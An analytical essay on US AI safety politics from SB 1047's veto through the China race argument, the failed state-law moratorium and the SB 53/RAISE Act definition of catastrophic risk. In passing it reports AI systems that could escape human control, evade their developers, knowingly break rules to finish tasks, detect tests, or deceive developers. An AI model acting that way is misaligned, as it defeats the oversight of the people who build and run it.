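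Lighter duties did not win over Republican legislators. At first, most of them did not vote. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* lists five Democrats in favor and neither Republican voting in a Senate committee in May, and LegiScan lists eight Democrats in favor and three Republicans absent in an Assembly committee in June. The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and approved the amended version 30 to 9 in August. Republicans held nine Senate seats by then, so the second vote may well have split exactly along party lines.

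The Assembly's vote of 48 to 16 followed party lines less closely. Two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted yes. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats, so about 16 of them voted no or did not vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no in California, because a bill needs a majority of all members to pass.

### Supporters and the dangers they named

The dispute outside the legislature crossed party lines. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, wrote on X on August 26 that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" on August 16.

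Wiener usually argued for the bill using the mass-casualty meaning of "catastrophic". Fortune (2024) described the bill as an attempt to stop people from using AI to launch cyberattacks or perfect biological weapons. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* (2024). His written statement to the Assembly committee mentioned the last decade's experience of unchecked new technology but not extinction.

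The committee's staff were less cautious, writing that the amended bill would give the state strong oversight of AI systems that might escape human control, "potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase from an open letter by current and former AI company employees. Senate staff cited the 2023 extinction statement in response to Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had said the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Extinction warnings helped persuade legislators' staff that experts were worried, even though Wiener presented the bill to the public as protection against weapons and hackers.

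In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It asked him to drop the new state division and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that occurred instead of policing companies beforehand. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. The definition of critical harm had changed little between the two letters, so the lighter duties on companies are the likelier reason for the shift.

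Some supporters had other concerns. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers, urged Newsom to sign the bill, although it did not protect actors' likenesses or jobs. Newsom had just signed two other bills on digital replicas. The Assembly committee's list of supporters included the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation, as well as AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, which gave people a reason to support the bill whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

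### Opponents

Industry opponents mostly warned of lost growth, which falls under the economic-loss meaning of "catastrophic." Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, told Wiener that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and endanger open-source models that small businesses relied on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). CalChamber's coalition included groups with no obvious stake in frontier models, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. This looks like ordinary business opposition to regulation, regardless of what the bill was meant to prevent.

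OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead argued in an August 21 letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of the implications for national security. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. His position was compatible with Altman's request fifteen months earlier that Congress consider licensing. But Congress was not close to passing a law, so following Kwon's advice would have left OpenAI with no binding rules for the time being.

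Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill. He said companies could not avoid the law by moving, because it would apply to anyone doing business in California. He also cited endorsements from former defense officials to show that people concerned with national security did not all agree with OpenAI. His answer about relocation is persuasive for existing companies, since few developers could give up the California market, but less so for new laboratories, which investors might put elsewhere if they disliked the signal the law sent.

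Opponents were already making a form of the race argument, but at this stage they usually feared that California would lose its lead. Encina Advisors (2024), in an economic analysis on a CalChamber site, warned that AI companies might be drawn to other states, since moving there would be cheaper than moving overseas. A federal law would solve the problem of companies moving between states but would not address worries about China.

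The most damaging Democratic opposition came from Congress. On August 15, Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Lofgren had already complained to Wiener that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and job displacement. Legislators were now applying the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms to a particular bill. The charge was not entirely fair, because the bill's main examples were weapons and cyberattacks, and California's legislature was passing other bills on deepfakes and misinformation.

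### The veto

Newsom's main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

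He rejected two of the opponents' favorite arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role where national security was involved. He added that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

Newsom's criticism about size was partly right. Only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, and the bill would not have covered a cheap model designed for biology, however dangerous it was. But a state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, so the bill was more adaptable than he suggested. He also did not propose extending the bill, which is the usual remedy for a law that covers too little. His complaint about basic functions is harder to defend. The duties depended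 on whether a model could cause a critical harm, and a model that helps people write emails may also be able to help them attack a power grid.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in his line-by-line reply, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), that the bill's requirements were mostly to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (The Verge, 2024). The sponsors' joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world because 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in California. Newsom had opened his message with the same figure, and Encina Advisors had used it to show what the state stood to lose.

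### Why the bill fell

The bill's definition of catastrophe was probably not the main obstacle. The legislature passed the definition by wide margins, and Newsom accepted in his veto message that the danger was worth acting on, though governors don't always give their real reasons in public. At a Salesforce conference on September 17, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source development. Doubts about hypothetical risks therefore seem to have had some influence, but he raised them together with concerns about harm to the industry.

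The bill's duties mattered more. Two of Newsom's criticisms closely matched those of CalChamber, which had told legislators months earlier that small models could be riskier than large ones and that the state should regulate high-risk uses instead of the technology. After the veto, the group thanked him for stopping a bill that would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk" (CalChamber's statement (2024)). The duties are hard to separate from the fears for California's industry, because people feared what the duties would do to it. However, the August amendments satisfied Anthropic but did not change OpenAI's or Newsom's position, which suggests that the fear did not depend on the details.

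SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is the best evidence that SB 1047's definition of critical harm was not the main reason for his veto. SB 53 listed much the same harms, plus models that evade their developers' control, under the more alarming name of "catastrophic risk". But it had no ban on release, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025). An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had also made signing a bill politically easier by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Still, if Newsom had objected mainly to the definition in SB 1047, he would have had at least as much reason to veto SB 53.

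## 2021 to 2025: losing to China becomes the catastrophe to avoid

As part of the campaign against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, where Californians could read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's 2026 history of the idea. By the summer of 2025, the White House had made the fear of losing that lead the basis of national AI policy.

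### From more spending to fewer rules

American officials began to worry about losing an AI race in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. At this stage, the fear of losing to China was mostly a reason for the government to do more.

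Marc Andreessen used the same fear to argue that the government should do less. His 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" opposed AI safety regulation at a time when extinction warnings in the news were being used to support it. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not.

Even executives who took the dangers of AI seriously made a similar argument. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. He also said pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

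The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the military case in June 2024 in his essay series "Situational Awareness". In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He called for a trillion-dollar program to build computing and energy capacity. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his forecast, though that doesn't make it wrong.

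That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Like the 2021 commission, it wanted a large public program. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation.

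In 2025 the emphasis moved to removing rules. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, January 20. The next day Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI already had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned European allies against partnering with authoritarian governments on technology. In May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

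The administration published "America's AI Action Plan" on July 23. It begins by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan and asks what the country is racing toward. The actions included removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data center construction, discouraging state AI regulation and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. The plan also included a smaller set of safety measures, such as testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to understand and control AI systems. The administration's focus on the race therefore did not exclude all safety measures, but the ones in the plan put few burdens on developers.

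Biden's and Trump's officials agreed that losing to China would be a disaster, but they adopted very different policies. According to Transformer, many of Biden's advisers thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China the necessary chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which was a reason to sell American technology widely. Fear of losing to China therefore cannot by itself explain the change in policy. The White House had also changed parties, and the new advisers came from a different group of companies and investors.

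Democrats used this language too. At Cruz's hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. He also wanted safeguards, and Democrats often argued that good rules would strengthen American leadership.

### What companies asked for, and what their leaders write

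Abiri examines the suggestions AI companies sent in March 2025, when the White House asked for input on the action plan. He argues that the companies adopted the language of national security to ask for what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety oversight in exchange for speed.

| Company | How it described the contest | Some of what it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government; relief from a "patchwork" of state rules |
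| Google | A "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China advancing its efforts to build AI with military as well as civilian uses | Fewer barriers to deploying AI; more energy; federal capacity to test powerful models quickly |

OpenAI used the argument most freely. Transformer notes that the company's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. This is good evidence that OpenAI found the argument useful, because the case for using copyrighted books without permission does not obviously depend on competition with China.

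The submissions are weaker evidence that companies caused the administration's policy. The companies wrote them after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had spoken in Paris, so they may have been telling officials what they wanted to hear. The submissions also differ more than Abiri's label suggests. Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test models, which is a form of oversight.

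Executives' essays give a broader picture of how they think. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) identified 19 people who run or fund the leading AI companies, and analyzed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 by the seven who had written most. He marked sentences that expressed excessive faith in technology, such as the belief that it will create a utopia or is the main driver of progress, and noted how each text handled worries about AI. He scored each text by taking a weighted count of the sentences promoting that faith, per 1,000 words, and subtracting a similar count of those challenging it.

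Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with a claim that technology drives progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks but then justified them, played them down or proposed a technical fix. The other was a manifesto in which Andreessen acknowledged no concerns. Five of the seven authors showed more faith in their later text than in their earlier one. But the most critical texts, including one by Amodei, also date from after the launch of ChatGPT, so the executives had become more divided as well as more optimistic.

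Pérez-Urbina did not code references to China, so the study offers little direct evidence about the race argument. He suggests competition with China as one cause of the shift, alongside technical breakthroughs and commercial pressure. The study's measure is a poor substitute for coding those references, because Sam Altman's 2024 article on whether democracies or authoritarian states would control AI scored only moderately, while his essay of the same year about shared prosperity scored among the highest. Each author's trend also rests on only two texts.

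### The argument in four premises

Politicians usually compress the race argument into a sentence, as House Speaker Mike Johnson did in September 2026. To show that a safety rule at home would hand victory to China, they would need four premises:

1. The race has a finish line, a level of AI that gives whoever reaches it first a lasting advantage.
2. China is close enough to get there first.
3. Safety rules slow American developers by a meaningful amount.
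4. The speed of development decides who wins.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* divides the argument slightly differently, but notes that people usually debate whether there is a race and don't examine the argument's other assumptions.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind the premise that the AI race can be won outright, under the name "dominance doctrine". On this reasoning, AI systems first become able to do most AI research. Progress then accelerates, and even a small lead keeps growing because the leader has the best systems doing the research. Finally, the leader uses its AI to invent weapons, cyberattacks or missile defenses that can cheaply disable a rival's forces, perhaps including its nuclear forces.

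AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues say is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. The military step is much less certain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

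The Trump administration has been inconsistent about whether the AI race has an end. In September 2026 the president declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that it does. But if winning means that most countries use American technology, as Sacks said, the race has no end, and a company that loses customers one year can win them back the next. A rule that delays a model by a month would then cost some sales, which is much less serious than national defeat.

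**How close China is**

In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent, according to Stanford figures that Abiri cites. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Such tests can exaggerate the convergence, since scores bunch together once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the overall gap at one or two years in an undated remark that appears in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race*.

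At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. The United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI in 2025, and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. American chip restrictions have made AI development more expensive in China, but developers there have adapted with more efficient models and software, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. China is therefore close enough for the second premise to be plausible.

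The closeness is a problem for the first premise, because if China can almost catch up within about a year while spending far less, American leads don't last long. Abiri concludes that deregulation accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Believers in a finish line can reply that followers will no longer be able to catch up once AI does most of the research. Past convergence can't settle whether they are right, but their argument for racing does depend on the future being unlike the recent past.

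The premise that safety rules would hurt American competitiveness matters most for an ordinary safety bill, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI and Google asserted in their submissions that badly designed rules would do so. Abiri replies with examples from other fields. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average authorization time by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that governments can make regulation faster, but not that a new safety rule would place no burden on an AI developer.

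His article also contains evidence for the other side. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Abiri uses that example to rebut the idea that Chinese developers work without rules, but it also shows that requiring approval before release can delay a leading developer. Later Chinese models usually cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit.

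How much a rule slows developers therefore depends on the kind of rule. Requiring a government license before every release could well matter in a race where the leaders are months apart. A requirement to publish a safety plan, like the one in California's SB 53, takes staff time but imposes no waiting period. The race argument is much stronger against a pause than against a reporting rule, though politicians often use it against both.

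Staying ahead of China depends on keeping inventions secure as well as on speed. Aschenbrenner wrote that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American AI laboratories drastically improved their security. In 2023 an intruder stole details of OpenAI's technology, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online. SB 1047 would have forced developers to protect their models from theft. Such a law might slow developers down and still help the United States stay ahead.

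Adoption also matters. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", including efficiency and the use of AI in physical machines. If using AI well in factories and armies matters more than inventing it first, the country that reaches the frontier later could still win. Someone worried about military defeat would then have more reason to push for changes to Pentagon purchasing than to oppose safety tests.

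### Is the race a "dangerous fiction"?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, attacks the race argument most directly. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In another paper, he writes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

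China's official documents support much of this. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an aging population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state program to build AGI would need. This evidence comes from a Transformer article based on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the article restates Ó hÉigeartaigh's case more than it confirms it. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risk.

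Other evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology", and the computer scientist Gao Wen called it a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the Communist Party's newspaper. Outsiders also know little about how Beijing makes decisions, and a secret program would not appear in a published plan.

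There is little public evidence that China's government is sprinting toward superintelligence, so it is fair to call that claim "fiction". The wider rivalry over chips, exports and military uses of AI is real. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and found a similar distinction. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they accept that countries could have an arms race in its military uses.

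In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI's capabilities could at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese officials believe that the United States is racing for global dominance, they have a reason to start racing too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research group New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the action plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

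### The case for not holding back alone

People can fear defeat by China without believing that superintelligence would give the winner permanent dominance. A temporary lead in cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or drones could decide a war over Taiwan, even if the other side caught up a year later. Amodei has written that democracies must "match and outclass" autocratic threats militarily, a line that Current Affairs quotes and criticizes. Preparing for such a war is a normal duty of government, and critics who show that dominance wouldn't be permanent have not answered this more modest concern.

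American law also can't bind Chinese developers. Beijing supports general principles for responsible AI, but warns against any international framework that might limit China's progress. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China (Ferguson (2026)), although they were reportedly considering official talks. A country that stopped training frontier models while its rival continued would take a real risk and have little to offer in return for a later agreement. Anthropic gives a similar reason, about rival companies, for no longer promising to pause alone.

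American developers would not be alone in carrying a regulatory burden, because China also restricts its AI companies. Since 2023, companies there have had to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public, and to respect "core socialist values". These rules mainly protect the Party's control over information, so they don't replace tests for whether AI could help people build weapons or escape human control. The Chinese government also worries about competition, and it dropped a plan to license all such services in advance when it finalized the 2023 rules.

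### Three dangers of a race to superintelligence

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. The first danger is that the United States might lose, and the second is war. Governments in a race would be tempted to automate military decisions, including nuclear ones, and could easily misjudge each other's strength because inspectors can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start such a war today, since most probably regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

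The third danger is losing control of AI. A race leaves less time to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend, discourages the two countries from cooperating on safety, and encourages secrecy. The least cautious developer might also finish first. Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to complete a task, and can often detect when they are being tested. But they argue mainly from theory and earlier arms races, and do not measure how much safety work a race has displaced.

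Aschenbrenner had used the danger of losing control as a reason to race. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote, because a country comfortably ahead could slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. The October paper raises several objections. China might attack before the United States finished, or refuse its terms. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. And a lead only improves safety if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, and the paper finds that the Trump administration has "shown little concern" for whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals. The last objection is the most damaging to the American version of the argument, because politicians who cite the race as a reason to reject safety rules are refusing to use the lead for the purpose that Aschenbrenner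 thought justified racing.

Rendall and his co-authors recommend that the United States share its research on controlling AI, even without a treaty, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its systems. American officials did something similar during the Cold War, when they told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But Hatz describes research on nuclear cooperation that found sharing more complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information about its own systems. A method for controlling advanced AI might likewise reveal a lot about how to build it.

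People who want to race to superintelligence and people who want to ban it often agree about how powerful it would be. According to Amadori and colleagues, the main difference is whether they think its makers could control it. The national-defeat and loss-of-control meanings are therefore closer than the politics suggests. Someone who came to doubt that Americans could control a superintelligence would have a reason to stop racing toward it, even if their opinion of the Chinese government had not improved.

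## 2025 to early 2026: a ban on state laws fails, and two states agree on a definition

In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted on a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which rested largely on the race argument. Ted Cruz had floated the idea at his May hearing on beating China, and Republicans put it into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules made it harder for American firms to compete with China, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

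The Senate's version would have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to cut the ban from ten years to five. During an all-night session, Blackburn abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

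That result exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Cruz voted to remove it, after remarking that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban was going to fail, and its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. The one senator who did, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the wider bill. But some Republicans clearly did oppose the ban. Budget legislation needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats, so the ban could have survived three Republican defections even with every Democrat against it.

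### Who defeated the ban

The opponents had different reasons. Blackburn said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, a Florida mother, said the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

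The "creators" were artists who feared AI copies of their voices and faces. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) noted that the ban could have stopped Blackburn's home state from enforcing its laws on AI-generated deepfakes. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

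Many Republicans objected to Washington overruling their states. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter against the ban that most Republican governors signed. More than 260 state lawmakers sent another, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators also worried that their states would lose popular grants for internet access.

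Jobs and catastrophic risk were less prominent. Organized labor probably had some part in defeating Cruz's compromise, since he blamed a teachers' union leader, among others, but the best-known statements against the ban were not about unemployment. AI safety advocates also opposed the ban. According to the Associated Press, they and state and local lawmakers argued that it was a gift to an industry trying to avoid accountability, an argument that would apply as much to a chatbot that harms a teenager as to a catastrophe.

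The terms of the failed compromise are better evidence of what mattered to senators. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that it made exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Those were the concerns Cruz thought he had to satisfy. He offered no exception for laws on catastrophic risk, even though New York's legislature had passed such a law, the RAISE Act, that same month. If the deal had held, New York and California might have had to choose between federal money and their laws on frontier models. People worried about catastrophe therefore benefited from a coalition that had formed mostly for other reasons.

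The vote also shows that the race argument can lose in a Republican Senate, even when the White House's technology advisers support it. Fear of China did not outweigh concern for children's safety and states' powers, both of which matter to many Republicans. But removing the ban put no duty on any company, so a senator could vote to remove it without supporting any particular safety rule.

### The December order

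The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. In July its AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission look for state rules that interfered with its work. In December Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, describes both the plan and the order.

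An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and on much the same financial pressure as the Senate's version of the ban. It did not need a vote in Congress, so the coalition that had won 99 to 1 could not vote it down. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override "cumbersome" state laws.

Despite the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act a week later, on December 19, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

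### One definition in two states

California had acted first. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

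- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law then excludes information from a model if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that underlies chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including lawful military uses of AI, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property.

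The legislature added these exclusions while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Most have an obvious purpose. For example, without the exclusion for shares, a model that embarrassed a company worth $100 billion might cause a "catastrophe" by reducing its market value by 1 percent.

New York adopted the same definition after its bill was renegotiated. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and imposed stricter duties. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When she signed the bill, she wrote that the original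 version would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

She signed the agreed amendments in March 2026, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments adopted California's definition almost word for word. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

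The definition applies only to models above the 10^26 computing threshold, and most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. CSIS cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded the threshold as of May 2026. About fifteen more had used at least a tenth of that amount. A disaster caused by one of those fifteen would mostly fall outside both laws, however many people it killed.

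### Five cases

The cases below assume a model large enough for the laws to apply. The laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state and define those separately from catastrophic risk, so an event can meet one definition without meeting the other.

| Case | Is it a catastrophic risk? | Must the developer report an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-aided attack kills 60 people | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Yes, on the same condition |
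| A cyberattack does $2 billion of damage | Yes, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the loss was of property | Yes, on the same condition |
| A model escapes control and harms nobody | Only if a disaster was a foreseeable and material risk | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
| A stock market crash wipes out share values | No | No |
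| China takes the lead in AI | No | No |

An attack that kills 60 people meets the casualty threshold, and so does one that kills 40 and seriously injures 20. The type of weapon matters as much as the number of victims. A nerve agent attack qualifies if the model helped the attackers make the agent and they could not have found similar instructions elsewhere. An attack with a fertilizer truck bomb normally would not qualify, because the definition doesn't list conventional explosives and the attackers themselves were in charge.

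Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes is one of four kinds of critical safety incident. After the nerve agent attack, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened in New York. If people were still in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

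Whether a cyberattack counts as catastrophic under the two laws depends on whether a human was overseeing the model. If a model broke into a network and destroyed $2 billion of data on its own, the attack would probably qualify, since both laws count intangible property. The same damage would not count if a criminal gang directed the model step by step. SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

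The kind of loss matters too. Stolen money is lost property, but sales a company missed while its systems were down are harder to classify. A ransomware campaign that took $20 million from each of 100 companies might also fail the test if a court treated it as 100 separate incidents.

The escape case shows most clearly how the definition handles loss of control. Evading control is on the list, but the definition still requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm doesn't have to occur, so if an escaped model could plausibly have attacked a power grid, the escape may have posed a catastrophic risk even though it ended harmlessly.

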